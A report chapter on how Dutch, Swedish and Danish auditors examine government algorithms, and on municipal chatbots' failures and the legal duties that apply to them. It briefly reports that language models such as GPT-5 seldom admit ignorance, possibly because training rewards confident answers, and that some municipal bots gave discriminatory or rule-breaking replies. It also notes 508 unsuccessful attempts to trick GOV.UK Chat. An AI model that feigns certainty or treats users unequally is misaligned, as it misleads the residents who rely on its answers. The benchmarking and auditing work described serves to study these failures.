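Charlotta Kronblad lost her case partly because only Gothenburg had direct evidence of how its software placed pupils. An auditor can usually request documents and interview staff without first proving that something is wrong, so an audit can examine systems whose workings an authority has not disclosed. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which examines central government, published a method for auditing algorithms on 26 January 2021, eleven days after the Dutch government resigned over childcare benefits.

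### From risks to questions

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) sets out a method of about 60 questions, each linked to a risk. An auditor first establishes what the algorithm is for, whether it uses personal data, whether it learns and whether it acts without a person. The answers determine which questions apply. The auditor then scores the organisation's replies to see how well it controls the risks.

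The questions fall under four headings, and a fifth theme, ethics, is part of all four. The table applies one question from each heading to the robot that handled Maja's application. The examples of evidence are invented.

| Heading | Question, in short | Evidence for Maja's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Does anyone monitor the algorithm regularly? | The last few monitoring reports and the name of the person responsible |
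| Model and data | Which checks ensure that the data processing is accurate and complete? | Test results for cases with an outdated housing benefit |
| Privacy | Is the logic clear enough to the people affected? | The privacy statement |
| IT general controls | Can the organisation verify changes to the code? | A log showing who made, tested and approved each change |

Only three of the questions mention bias or discrimination, while 16 concern IT general controls such as passwords, access rights and backups. The Court built the framework largely from existing standards for IT management, information security and privacy. These controls matter because without a log of changes, nobody can tell which version of the robot calculated Maja's assistance. But they don't prevent the robot from subtracting a benefit she no longer receives.

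The Court tried out the questions on three algorithms: a decision tree that recommends which citizens' applications to check, a system that detects unusual objects, and face recognition for entry to a building or site. All three largely met the privacy requirements. For two of them, officials could not show that the IT controls worked. One reason was that another organisation managed the algorithm, and officials assumed it had proper controls.

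One agency designed its algorithm to flag problems with applications without explaining why, so that assessors would do their own checks. In the childcare benefits scandal, similarly unexplained flags left officials searching files for anything wrong. The Court repeated the agency's reasoning but did not report any test of what the assessors actually did.

Privacy law also hindered the audit. One organisation had not stored the data its algorithm used, so the auditors could not determine later whether it had treated people fairly.

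The Court concluded that the only algorithms making automated decisions were simple ones with no effect on citizens. Its evidence did not fully support this. It had analysed 86 algorithms that the ministries selected themselves, and it did not check whether the ministries' lists were complete. Hardly any ministry had a full list of its own algorithms. The Court's report also describes a decision tree that determines whether owners of listed houses are entitled to a grant, which does affect those owners. The report discusses SyRI but not the childcare benefits model, although the data protection authority had published its findings on that model six months earlier.

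### Nine algorithms, three passes

The Court itself chose the algorithms for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It looked for systems with a large impact on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, across a mix of policy areas and techniques. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

| Organisation and purpose | Result |
|---|---|
| Driver testing office: medical fitness to drive | Met all requirements |
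| Fine collection agency: matching traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency: checking benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Police: forecasting where and when crime is likely | No check for bias |
| Migration directorate | No agreement with the outside manager on who was responsible for what |
| Identity data office: quality of passport photos | The same gap, no assessment of data protection, and no way to verify that the algorithm judged photos correctly |
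| Benefits branch of the tax office: housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank: state pension | Weak IT controls |
| Enterprise agency: pandemic support for businesses | Weak IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The passport photo finding is the most worrying for equal treatment. If the software judged some faces less accurately than others, it could reject some people's photos more often, and the office could not have found out.

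The housing benefit algorithm automatically pays out on applications that meet all the conditions and passes the rest to an official. The Court had therefore found automated decisions with an obvious effect on citizens, 16 months after reporting that there were none.

A pass showed that the organisation had the basic risks under control, but not that the algorithm's results were good for the people concerned. The Benefits Intelligence Agency passed, but in its review of the social affairs ministry for 2021, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Ministerie van SZW*, the Court found that the minister knew too little about how municipalities used certain data and how this affected people on benefits.

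The state secretary for digitalisation promised to work on the faults at once. The police and the migration service responded differently, and the Court called their reaction particularly worrying in its announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The police have since discontinued their forecasting system, according to NL Times, but it is unclear how much the audit contributed.

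The Court also warned that switching a system off can carry risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### A count based on what agencies reported

In 2024 the Court asked 70 central government organisations to list the AI systems they used or had tried in the previous five years, and all of them replied. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) counted 433 systems, of which 120 were in use and 167 were current experiments. Only 22 of the 433 (5%) were in the public algorithm register, though not all of them had to be registered.

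The organisations said they had assessed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems in use or under trial (46%). They had not assessed 81 systems and did not know whether they had assessed the other 74. Even a third of the systems they considered high-risk had no assessment. The organisations also could not say whether 42 of the 120 systems in use were performing as expected.

These figures show what the organisations knew about their own systems. The Court verified neither the lists nor the assessments, and "assessed" could mean anything from a full human rights study to a short checklist. The organisations also classified their own systems under the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. Three organisations each put fingerprint-comparison software in a different category, though they may have used it for different purposes. Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, pointed out in *AI deployed chiefly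 to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that "there's an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk", because fewer requirements then apply.

The survey missed several kinds of system that have harmed people or could. It excluded rule-based systems, so criteria like the three DUO used to select students would not have counted. It did not cover municipalities. It also left out officials' use of chatbots such as ChatGPT on personal accounts, so it could not have found a case like the AI-written passage in Glostrup's decision.

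### What the auditors say in 2026

The Court now examines individual algorithms in its yearly reviews of ministries. Its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek* for 2024 covered a risk scan that UWV uses to look for people who may be unemployed through their own fault. In May 2026, the Court asked for improvements to an algorithm that Customs uses for export checks, in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026).

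It also examined iTrechter, a police system that uses profiles. When a parliamentary committee asked whether anyone checked the system for discriminatory bias, the Court replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that the police gave objective grounds for the characteristics in each profile it had examined, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. The police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. They had also not made a data protection impact assessment, and for about half of the profiles they had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data.

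This finding is more specific than most of those from 2022, and parliament can use it to decide what to demand from the minister. But it describes missing safeguards and gives no figure for how often the profiles single out people from a particular group.

Welfare and other public agencies have made limited progress on such figures. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) discusses a 2025 study of agencies that use software to select files for checks. The agencies had taken first steps towards testing for bias but did not yet test routinely. When they issued decisions, they did not tell people that risk selection had played a role, although some were preparing to do so.

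The ministry also reports that an employee always handles a selected file before any decision with legal consequences, which it calls meaningful human intervention. This claim is based on what the agencies told the researchers, and the ministry warns that the study was too limited to generalise from. The experiments on human review give good reason to ask how often those employees reject a selection.

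Privacy law is one obstacle to testing whether a model disadvantages people of a certain ethnic origin. The test may require data on origin, which the law protects especially strictly, and the ministry is still working out when agencies may use such data. The government's economic research bureau is developing a "selectivity scan", and the national standards institute is coordinating work on an agreed method for testing profiling algorithms.

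The data protection authority publishes its own overview of risks, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*. The February 2026 edition concentrates on recruitment, where the authority sees AI spreading quickly. Such an overview can warn agencies about a type of risk, but it cannot replace testing a particular welfare model. Faults also keep appearing outside the nine organisations the Court selected, for example at the probation service (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026).

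### Sweden's audit and a joint guide

The Swedish National Audit Office looked more closely at results in its 2020 audit of automated decisions. It found that automation had made decisions faster and more uniform. It also found that agencies did little monitoring, which means they could not know how many of the decisions were wrong.

The audit counted a decision as automated only if software made it without an official. It therefore left out the model that the Swedish social insurance agency was then using to select parents for investigation, which treated women unfairly but made no decisions about benefits.

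The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom had meanwhile written a joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). It covers many of the same topics as the Dutch framework, including project management, data and security, but with more detail on the model itself. It explains how auditors can try to reproduce a model's results and compare its errors between groups. These checks require staff who can read code and work with large data sets, and the agency must have kept the data.

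### Asking about human rights before launch

The *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, or IAMA, is a Dutch questionnaire about human rights that an authority can use while it can still change or drop a project. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021. A team discusses four subjects in turn:

1. why the authority wants the algorithm, and on what legal basis
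2. which data and what type of algorithm it will use
3. how staff will use the output, and who will supervise it
4. which fundamental rights the algorithm affects, and whether its purpose justifies this

The team should include the project leader, a data specialist, a lawyer and people who know the work. It can also invite an ethicist or representatives of the people affected. In the last part, the team judges how seriously the algorithm would interfere with a right, whether it would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm. If a score ranked Maja for a fraud check, the team would have to explain why checking every tenth application at random, as Trelleborg did, was not enough.

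Dutch law does not generally require an IAMA. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but it does not require them to use the IAMA. In the 2024 survey, most organisations that had assessed risks had looked at privacy. One found the IAMA unsuitable for its system and used its own framework. Many said a full assessment took a lot of time and they did not know when it was good enough, so some began with a shorter scan.

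There is little evidence that the IAMA changes projects. Algemene Rekenkamer lists reasons why organisations ended AI experiments, including weak predictions and negative advice from the legal department, but reports no case where an IAMA was the reason. Amsterdam's impact assessments did not stop Smart Check either. An assessment might still have improved a project's design without anyone recording it. The interior ministry is developing the IAMA further. The IAMA's main weakness is that the team answers its questions before the system has produced any results, so the discussion can expose an unlawful purpose or an obvious proxy, but not a bias that appears only in live use, as Amsterdam's did.

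### Why outsiders found more bias

In October 2021, nine months after the Court's reassuring first report, the DutchNews.nl article *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported Amnesty International's findings on the childcare benefits system. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Court, which was surveying algorithms across government, while Amnesty was examining a scandal that others had already documented. But the same difference appears in Rotterdam, where the court of audit warned of possible bias and Lighthouse Reports later measured it.

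Official bodies can measure bias too, as the Swedish inspectorate ISF did in 2018. Unlike most auditors, it had the results of investigations into people chosen at random and knew which groups those people belonged to. Auditors who receive a policy document, a risk analysis and a list of passwords can judge only whether the organisation is well run.

This focus on process goes beyond algorithms. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2025) noted that the minister's supervision of UWV and the Social Insurance Bank relies largely on the agencies' internal auditors, and covers whether processes meet the requirements but not whether their outcomes do. Checking processes costs less than checking outcomes, and an auditor can apply the same questions to a pension calculation and a face recognition system. It also makes it possible to measure outcomes later, because nobody can test a system that has no stated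 purpose, no stored data and no record of changes. But an agency can improve all its paperwork and still investigate innocent single mothers more often than other people.

Auditors also examined these systems late. For its 2022 audit, the Court selected only algorithms already in use, so it could not have prevented their first errors. Rotterdam had been ranking benefit recipients for about four years when its court of audit reported, and the childcare benefits model dated from 2013. In 2021 the Court recommended turning its framework into requirements for developers. Five years later, the interior ministry was still working on a version of the government's algorithm guidance that auditors could use to check compliance.

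Auditors depend on others to act on their reports. Rotterdam suspended its model in the year its auditors reported, whereas the Court had to ask a minister to put pressure on the police. Giving auditors the power to switch systems off would carry its own risks, as the Social Insurance Bank's experience suggests. A data protection authority can already stop unlawful processing of personal data, and an audit that includes error rates for different groups would give it much stronger grounds for doing so than a list of missing documents.

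## What are municipal chatbots doing now, and how do they fail?

The Netherlands Court of Audit left municipalities out of its 2024 survey of AI, so it did not count the chatbots and telephone assistants they use to answer questions. Web specialists, academics and a journalist have tested some of these assistants and found failures on basic questions, such as opening hours and how to complain. Not all of the failures involved a language model.

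### What is in use

Gem, an assistant shared by several Dutch municipalities, picks its replies from a national library of prewritten answers. Digital Government's *AI model GPT-NL to start trial with virtual assistant Gem* (2026) says that Gem serves about 2.8 million residents, and that the lack of generative AI limits what it can do and makes it relatively expensive to maintain. In February 2026 ICTU, a foundation that carries out IT projects for the Dutch government, announced a trial in which 27 municipalities would test Gem with GPT-NL, a language model that Dutch public institutes trained only on lawfully obtained text. ICTU promised details of the trials in the autumn.

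According to the Algorithm Register, residents' ratings influence which answers Gem reuses. But residents seldom know whether an answer is complete, so a clear answer that leaves out an exception could still get high ratings.

Muni, the Danish counterpart, has been running since 2020. *MUNI* (Ahlgren, 2023), a presentation by a linguist at Aarhus municipality, lists about 7,000 built-in answers on 50 topics, a link to the appointment system and a function that searches web pages. DKNYT's *Chatbotten Muni er blevet klogere til gavn for 40 kommuner* reports that version 2.0 extended the bot from selected topics, such as ordering a passport, to everything on the municipal websites. The project text still calls Muni "FAQ-based". The Danish ombudsman has asked Aarhus, among other things, whether a language model now writes any of Muni's replies.

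Other municipalities let a model write the answer. Esbjerg built its assistant with the supplier InDialog, combining ChatGPT with the content of its website, according to a text quoted by Folketingets Ombudsmand. In the Dutch municipality of Wijchen, a bot called Robin sends each question to OpenAI, whose model writes a reply from pages on the municipal website, according to Algorithm Register's *Chatbot municipal website*. Gemeente Montferland's *DPIA Chatbot 2.0* (2024), a published impact assessment, describes a chatbot that also combines retrieval with a language model but runs entirely on the municipality's own servers.

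Municipalities also differ in how they involve staff. Zeist's chatbot has answered questions on its own since January 2026. Employees monitor the conversations, which the municipality keeps for three months, according to the Algorithm Register's *Chatbot*. In Hilversum, a bot called Hilly replies first on WhatsApp and an employee takes over when it has no answer, according to the Municipality of Hilversum's *AI chatbot Hilly*. Norway's shared platform for municipal chatbots started in Sandefjord in 2017, according to the supplier's description on Puzzel, an online marketplace.

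Telephone assistants range from simple switchboards to bots that hold a conversation. Odense's robot transfers callers or texts them a link. Esbjerg was one of the first Danish municipalities to have an AI robot, Berta, answer the phone, but had switched it off by October 2024. *In Doesburg neemt AI de telefoon op* (van Trigt, November 2026) describes Iris, an AI agent that answers the phone for the small Dutch municipality of Doesburg. Callers hear at once that Iris is an AI. It deals with some questions itself and transfers other calls to the right department. Doesburg's contact centre has only one and a half full-time posts and also staffs the reception desk. The municipality therefore hopes that Iris will reduce the workload, but the receptionist has not noticed any difference.

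Governments also want more municipalities and agencies to share the same assistant. The Dutch municipal association VNG plans to use a subsidy from the interior ministry to offer Montferland's chatbot to other municipalities, according to Gemeente.nu's *Montferland koploper met huisgemaakte AI*. In October 2026 Denmark's Agency for Digital Government chose the company Nine to help build a common assistant, first for the citizen portal borger.dk and the health portal sundhed.dk. The assistant is meant to give general guidance that spans several authorities, but EconoTimes' *Denmark Awards Nine Contract for Shared Public-Sector AI Assistant* gives no launch date. With a shared assistant, small municipalities don't have to build their own, but a wrong answer reaches residents in all of them.

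### The right answer to another question

Muni has already had this problem. In June 2026 a journalist from the Danish outlet ExtraFokus asked it who handles complaints from people who disagree with a municipal decision. Muni replied with the procedure for complaining about a parliamentary election and gave the email address for election matters. The journalist got the same answer in two municipalities that use the same underlying system. In another test, an imaginary resident whose application for home help had been refused wanted to know their rights, and Muni explained the rules on loans for housing deposits.

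Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Aarhus Kommunes chatbot og andre AI-projekter* (2026) quotes these results from the journalist's letter. The ombudsman has not confirmed them, and two questions cannot show how often Muni fails. But both are ordinary questions for someone in a dispute with the welfare office.

Muni's statements about elections and deposit loans may all have been correct, but it matched the question to the wrong answer. Nobody has published an explanation. Perhaps the library had no entry on complaints about municipal decisions, so the software chose the closest entry that mentioned complaining. If so, an employee could fix the problem for every municipality on the system by writing one new entry.

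A resident would probably notice this mistake, because they asked about home help and got an answer about deposits. They would still not know where to complain, and the deadline would get closer while they looked elsewhere.

### Thirty-six town halls on a public holiday

Wiep Hamstra, owner of the Dutch company De Staat van het Web, and Jules Ernst, a digital accessibility specialist, tested the 36 municipal chatbots they found in the Netherlands. On the Friday before Liberation Day, they asked whether the municipality would be open the next Monday. The holiday falls on 5 May, which was a Monday in 2025, so the correct answer was presumably no.

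Bouwer reports in *Researchers wipe the floor with municipal chatbots* that none of the 36 chatbots answered the question correctly. About 30 behaved like search engines and pointed to a web page that also lacked the right answer. The two researchers repeated the question over several weeks and saw no improvement. Bouwer's more detailed counts add up to more than 36, so only the general result is reliable.

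A receptionist could answer a question about "next Monday", but it is hard for software without access to the date or the holidays. The information missing from the websites is a more serious problem, because a chatbot that draws on a website cannot supply what the municipality never published. Hamstra and Ernst object that municipalities end up maintaining two systems, with the chatbot compensating for a poor website.

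The testers also asked about social assistance, waste collection, passports for a trip to Spain, plans for an asylum centre, and whether they could get a waiver, presumably of municipal taxes. Bouwer gives no scores for these questions. The bots were generally good at referring people to information, sometimes better than the website's own search function, and the older ones did relatively well. But some bots ended conversations without notice, and the testers found bias, security problems and barriers for people with disabilities. They concluded that municipalities should put a human first if a bot cannot do as well as one.

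*Benchmarking Municipal AI Chatbot Performance* (Rudzitis and Weißmüller, September 2025) is a broader comparison of the Dutch municipal systems with two commercial models. The researchers scored accuracy, completeness, sources, lawfulness, transparency, equality and privacy. ChatGPT-4o had a combined score of 95.7%, significantly higher than any municipal system's. Some municipal bots gave discretionary advice that broke Dutch rules on good governance, and the researchers also found discriminatory replies to users with "ethnic" names.

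The study used 26 prompts and recorded 326 exchanges. If every system received every prompt, the researchers tested about a dozen systems, probably because many municipalities use the same one. This sample is large enough to establish that a fault exists, but not how often residents encounter it. Because the study combined factual accuracy with other qualities in one score, it is also hard to tell how much of ChatGPT's lead came from accuracy.

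Neither test can show whether prewritten or generated answers are safer. Bouwer notes that it is unclear from Hamstra and Ernst's study how many of the municipalities used generative AI. Even if a lawyer approves every entry in an answer library, a resident can still receive the wrong one.

### One question, six possible faults

Suppose Maja asks a municipal chatbot, "My job has ended and I have 8,000 kroner in the bank. Can I get help with the rent?" The chatbot should tell her that she can apply for cash benefit and that the municipality can disregard savings this small. A chatbot that combines retrieval with a language model can fail at any step. The replies in the table are invented.

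| Step | Fault | What Maja might read |
|---|---|---|
| Software copies the website | Outdated page | A savings limit of 5,000 kroner from an old page |
| Software interprets the question | Misread question | How to apply for housing benefit, because she mentioned rent |
| Search program selects passages | Wrong passage | The rules on loans for housing deposits |
| Model summarises the passages | Missing exception | People with savings cannot receive cash benefit |
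| Model writes the reply | Invented detail | She must first attach six months of bank statements |
| Software decides whether to answer | Unjustified refusal | The chatbot cannot help with this question |

An exception can disappear at several of these steps. Maja could not tell from the reply alone which step had failed, and the municipality would need to see the selected passages to find out.

The faults also differ in how easily Maja would notice them. After a refusal, she knows she still has no answer and can phone. Advice on deposit loans looks wrong to anyone who has not asked about a deposit. Answers that give the old savings limit or leave out the exception are worse, because they are clear and relevant, so she would stop searching. The demand for bank statements might only delay her application, or she might give up because she cannot find them all.

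Preventing one fault can cause another. If the municipality instructs the model to answer only when the passages fully support a reply, the model will invent less but refuse more often. If the search program retrieves more passages, it is more likely to include the exception, but also more likely to include rules about another benefit.

A city may keep a chatbot online even after learning that it gives wrong answers, as New York did with its chatbot for small businesses. Reporters found in March 2024 that it repeatedly gave inaccurate answers about housing policy, labour law and consumer rights, and often advised businesses to break the law. A week later, Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that it would stay online while the city identified the problems, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

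### Models that seldom admit ignorance

A good chatbot has to recognise when it lacks the information for an answer. Amsterdam first measured this on its own staff. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Generative AI Pilot*, from June 2024, describes how the city gave 150 civil servants access to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 for four weeks. Analysts checked 106 of its answers to factual questions by hand:

| Result | Answers |
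|---|---|
| Correct | 62 |
| Wrong | 15 |
| Impossible to verify | 26 |
| Model said it did not know | 3 |

The analysts could classify 77 answers as right or wrong, and about four in five of those were right. Errors came mainly from outdated information and missing context. In one example the analysts adapted from real exchanges, the chatbot named a former mayor as the current one. The analysts advised the city to keep staff from relying on the tool for recent municipal developments. PONT Data&Privacy's *Municipality of Amsterdam launches AI assistant for civil servants* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the city introduced its own assistant, ChatAmsterdam, to all its officials for drafting texts and for summarising and analysing documents.

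GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Newer models know far more, but they are not necessarily better at admitting what they don't know. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), a study by city researchers and academics, examined over 30 models in Dutch. Nine experts from the municipality helped choose what to measure. They agreed that it is acceptable for a model not to answer as long as it is honest about its limits, so the researchers scored honesty separately from factual accuracy.

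The honesty test consists of 530 Dutch prompts that a model should not simply answer. Some rest on a false premise or lack necessary information. Others require more recent or more specialised knowledge than the model has, or ask it to handle something other than text. The score is the share of prompts for which the model acknowledged the problem. Three language models graded the replies, a method the researchers had first checked against human judgments.

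| Model | Factual accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate of all the models but scored worst on honesty. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty and still missed more than half of the problems. Samson and colleagues suggest that developers train recent models to seem helpful, which rewards confident answers over admissions of doubt, but they did not test this explanation.

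These scores do not measure how often a municipal chatbot would be wrong. The researchers tested the models without access to a municipal website, generally without special instructions, and with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. Stronger models have since appeared. Retrieval could remove many of the gaps, and an instruction to admit uncertainty might help with the rest. The experts wanted a test with retrieval from Amsterdam's own documents, which would be much closer to what residents use, but the first version of the benchmark does not include one.

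The result still matters when a municipality chooses a model, because picking the most accurate one from a ranking may mean getting the one least likely to ask Maja for a missing fact. A chatbot might need to know whether she has a partner or owns a car before it can say whether she qualifies, but a model that assumes the answer will sound more helpful than one that asks.

A good average score can hide a chatbot's bad answers. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) tests models on questions that people in Britain ask their government. All the models had very uneven results, with a "long tail" of unreliable answers, according to ODI, a British institute that works on open data. When the researchers gave the models examples to follow, the replies became shorter and less accurate. A municipality that adds a few example answers to its chatbot's instructions should therefore test whether they help.

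### What better measurement looks like

The British government has published much more about its assistant than most municipalities have about theirs. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services, using only guidance from the government website. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it roughly 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%.

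Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers. They counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, so a partial answer could fail, and incompleteness was a common reason for low marks. This standard is strict and sensible for benefits, where the missing part may be the exception that entitles someone to money.

The second important figure is how often the assistant answers at all. In the first pilot, it sometimes gave no answer because people had phrased their questions ambiguously. The team then let it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to the questions it answers, 100 suitable questions would produce:

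- 79 accurate answers
- 9 inaccurate or incomplete answers
- 12 questions without an answer

Maja would have roughly a four in five chance of a fully accurate reply. That may well be better than a hurried search of the website would give her, but Government Digital Service does not compare the assistant with its call centres. It reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. In the Dutch comparison, ChatGPT did better than every municipal bot. The two tests used different questions and standards, but together they suggest that a government's chatbot can outperform a general one if the government invests enough in it.

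Some of the British figures are less reliable than they look. Accuracy improved because of both the team's work and newer models, and the announcement does not separate their effects. It gives one accuracy figure for all topics, so accuracy on benefits questions could be well below 90%. The finding that 73% of app users considered the assistant useful appears to come from only 45 survey responses. The evidence on answer quality is much stronger, because the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot alone.

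The team also recorded 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and says none succeeded. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average because the team chose a slower, more accurate model. The chat could not transfer people to an adviser to discuss their own case. The team is working on this feature, which Hilversum's much smaller project already has.

A municipality cannot assume that GOV.UK's 90% applies to its own chatbot, because GOV.UK has a large staff, a single body of national guidance and thousands of test users. A Danish municipal website mixes national benefit rules with local opening hours, forms and telephone numbers, and a small town may have one person who updates it all. The town can still use the same method on a smaller scale, by asking caseworkers to mark 200 answers about benefits and counting refusals separately from errors.

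### Residents missing from the tests

The people who most need a correct answer from a welfare office are poorly represented in these trials. Amsterdam's pilot users were civil servants. Participants in GOV.UK's second pilot joined through Apple's system for testing unfinished apps, so they needed an iPhone and some technical confidence. The published results do not show whether the assistant worked as well for people with limited English, a disability or little experience of computers.

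The "ethnic" usernames in Rudzitis and Weißmüller's study come closest to a test of unequal treatment. Amsterdam's analysts tried something similar on GPT-3.5 by changing one word in a prompt and generating 100 replies to each version. In replies about how to apply for a passport in the Zuid district, the model mentioned the website almost twice as often as the phone number. For Zuidoost, a poorer district, it mentioned the two about equally often. The analysts called this a first glimpse, not a full study. It is also unclear which district's residents would be worse off, because somebody who struggles with forms may find a phone number more useful than a link.

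Language models have an advantage for residents who find official Dutch difficult. Samson and colleagues had them simplify texts that included Amsterdam's municipal communications, and nearly all scored four out of five. Software calculated these scores by comparing the rewritten sentences with existing simplified versions. To learn whether the texts are easier to use, researchers would have to test whether people with low literacy can follow them.

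Another weakness is that test questions may not be worded the way residents write. Language models generated the prompts for the Dutch honesty test from a set of examples, and people then corrected them. Maja might type "no job cant pay rent what now" on her phone, without mentioning her savings. If she wrote in Somali, the chatbot would also have to match her words to a Danish page. Esbjerg promises more than 90 languages in its project text but gives no accuracy figure for any of them, and Samson and colleagues warn that a model's performance in English does not reliably carry over to other languages.

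## Which legal duties apply when a chatbot only informs?

When a municipal chatbot wrongly tells Maja that people with savings cannot get help, it has normally not made a decision, so the municipality does not have to hear her first, give reasons or explain how to appeal. But it still has to guide her properly. Section 7 of the Danish Public Administration Act requires an authority to guide and assist people who contact it about matters within its field, as far as they need it, even if they have not applied for anything.

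Danish law goes further in welfare, where the act on legal protection in social matters requires a municipality to consider questions about help in light of every form of help available under social legislation. If Maja asks about her rent and is told only about loans for housing deposits, the guidance is inadequate even if every sentence is true. A report on generative AI that KL helped produce describes good communication with residents as a duty, not an optional extra or a way to save money.

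### What the Danish ombudsman wants to know

On 16 August 2026 the Danish ombudsman sent letters about AI to six municipalities and a ministry. Three of the letters mainly concern assistants that residents talk to: the Muni chatbot in Aarhus, Esbjerg's website chatbot and Odense's telephone robot. He asked almost identical questions about all three and gave each municipality until 11 October to reply.

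No replies or findings were public in early December, so the letters show which duties the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman thinks may apply, but not whether any municipality has breached them. The ombudsman plans to use the replies in further work on AI, which will be a focus area in the coming years.

The ombudsman asks how each municipality decided whether it needed a legal basis for its assistant, and whether any special rules on AI apply. A municipality probably doesn't need a new statute to tell people its opening hours, but handling personal data is harder to justify without one. If someone writes that they have lost their job and the software stores this with their phone number, the municipality is processing personal data. The Danish data protection authority requires a national legal basis for this, and the February 2026 order provides one only for employment services.

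A general law may fill the gap. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), a bill on public authorities' use of AI with personal data, was out for consultation from 14 September to 12 October. Küçüksu and Olsen report that an earlier draft lapsed when the government called an election. They also describe a "digital graveyard" of AI systems that the Danish state funded but authorities shelved before use. Several municipalities shut down all their systems, whatever their purpose, because they feared breaking the rules.

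In its *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til forslag til lov om udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), the Danish society of general practitioners (DSAM) explained that under the earlier draft, authorities would no longer have to find a specific basis in the law for their own sector. It pointed out that one broad rule would cover everything from routine administration to sensitive health information. Such a rule could permit a municipality to run a chatbot that handles personal data, but it would not ensure that the chatbot's answers were correct.

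The municipalities must explain how they meet their duties to give guidance and take notes, and how they make sure the assistant uses considerate language and supports trust in public administration. Guidance is difficult for a chatbot because residents often don't know what to ask. *I'm Disabled and Married to a Foreign Single Mother* (Simonsen, Steinstø et al., 2020) analysed conversations with a public agency's chatbot and found that people's lack of knowledge about the field was one source of inadequate or failed answers. An official who hears that Maja can't pay her rent can ask whether she has any income, but a chatbot that answers her question by matching the word "rent" to an article doesn't give her that guidance.

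The Danish duty to take notes mainly covers cases in which the authority will make a decision, so a question from somebody who has not applied may not trigger it. But if Maja has applied and tells the chatbot that her housing benefit has stopped, that fact matters to her case, and she would reasonably believe that she has told the municipality. Her caseworker will not see the information if the chatbot has no link to the case system.

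**Accuracy, storage and explanation.** The ombudsman also asks how the municipalities ensure that answers are correct, whether they store the answers, and how they check them over time. A municipality should be able to explain how the software interpreted a question and what it based the answer on.

Muni's operators can do some of this. A guide for administrators from Den Digitale Hotline, the municipal partnership behind Muni, shows that staff can open conversations from their own municipality, filter them by date and subject, and search them for particular words. After a journalist found Muni's misplaced answer about elections, Aarhus could therefore have searched for other residents who had received it. The system also records whether an employee has called the resident back. The guide does not cover how often staff use these functions.

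A prewritten answer is fairly simple to explain, because an employee can find the entry that the software chose. To explain a generated answer, the municipality needs to have kept the passages the software retrieved, its instructions and the model version. It is unclear which kind of answer Muni gives, because Aarhus Kommune's *Studentermedhjælper*, a job advertisement for a student assistant, states that the "FAQ-based" bot uses generative AI but does not explain what for.

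**Other ways to make contact.** Odense put its telephone robot on the municipality's main number in June 2025. According to the announcement quoted in Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Odense Kommunes voicebot og andre AI-projekter* (2026), the robot would transfer callers to the contact centre if it had not understood them after two attempts. Callers who wanted to speak English could ask for an employee directly.

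One of the ombudsman's employees then called about a complaint and could not reach a person without entering a CPR number, the Danish personal identity number. The employee reported this to the municipality by phone on 19 March 2026, and the ombudsman mentioned it again in August. This was a single call, and it is unclear from the letter whether the robot malfunctioned or worked as designed.

If Odense designed it this way, the requirement is hard to defend. A caller who wants to know where to send a complaint does not need to identify themselves, and EU data protection law limits authorities to the personal data they need for their purpose. Some callers have no Danish number, and others are relatives or advisers calling for somebody else. In Sweden, section 7 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to be available for contact with individuals, even when nobody has opened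 a case.

**Testing and follow-up.** Each municipality has to state when its assistant went live, what tests it ran beforehand and how it handles errors found through complaints or its own checks. The ombudsman also wants copies of any impact assessments and evaluations. He asks Esbjerg why it switched off its telephone robot, Berta, and requests any documents about that decision. Other municipalities could learn from the answer whether the robot gave poor guidance, annoyed callers or cost too much.

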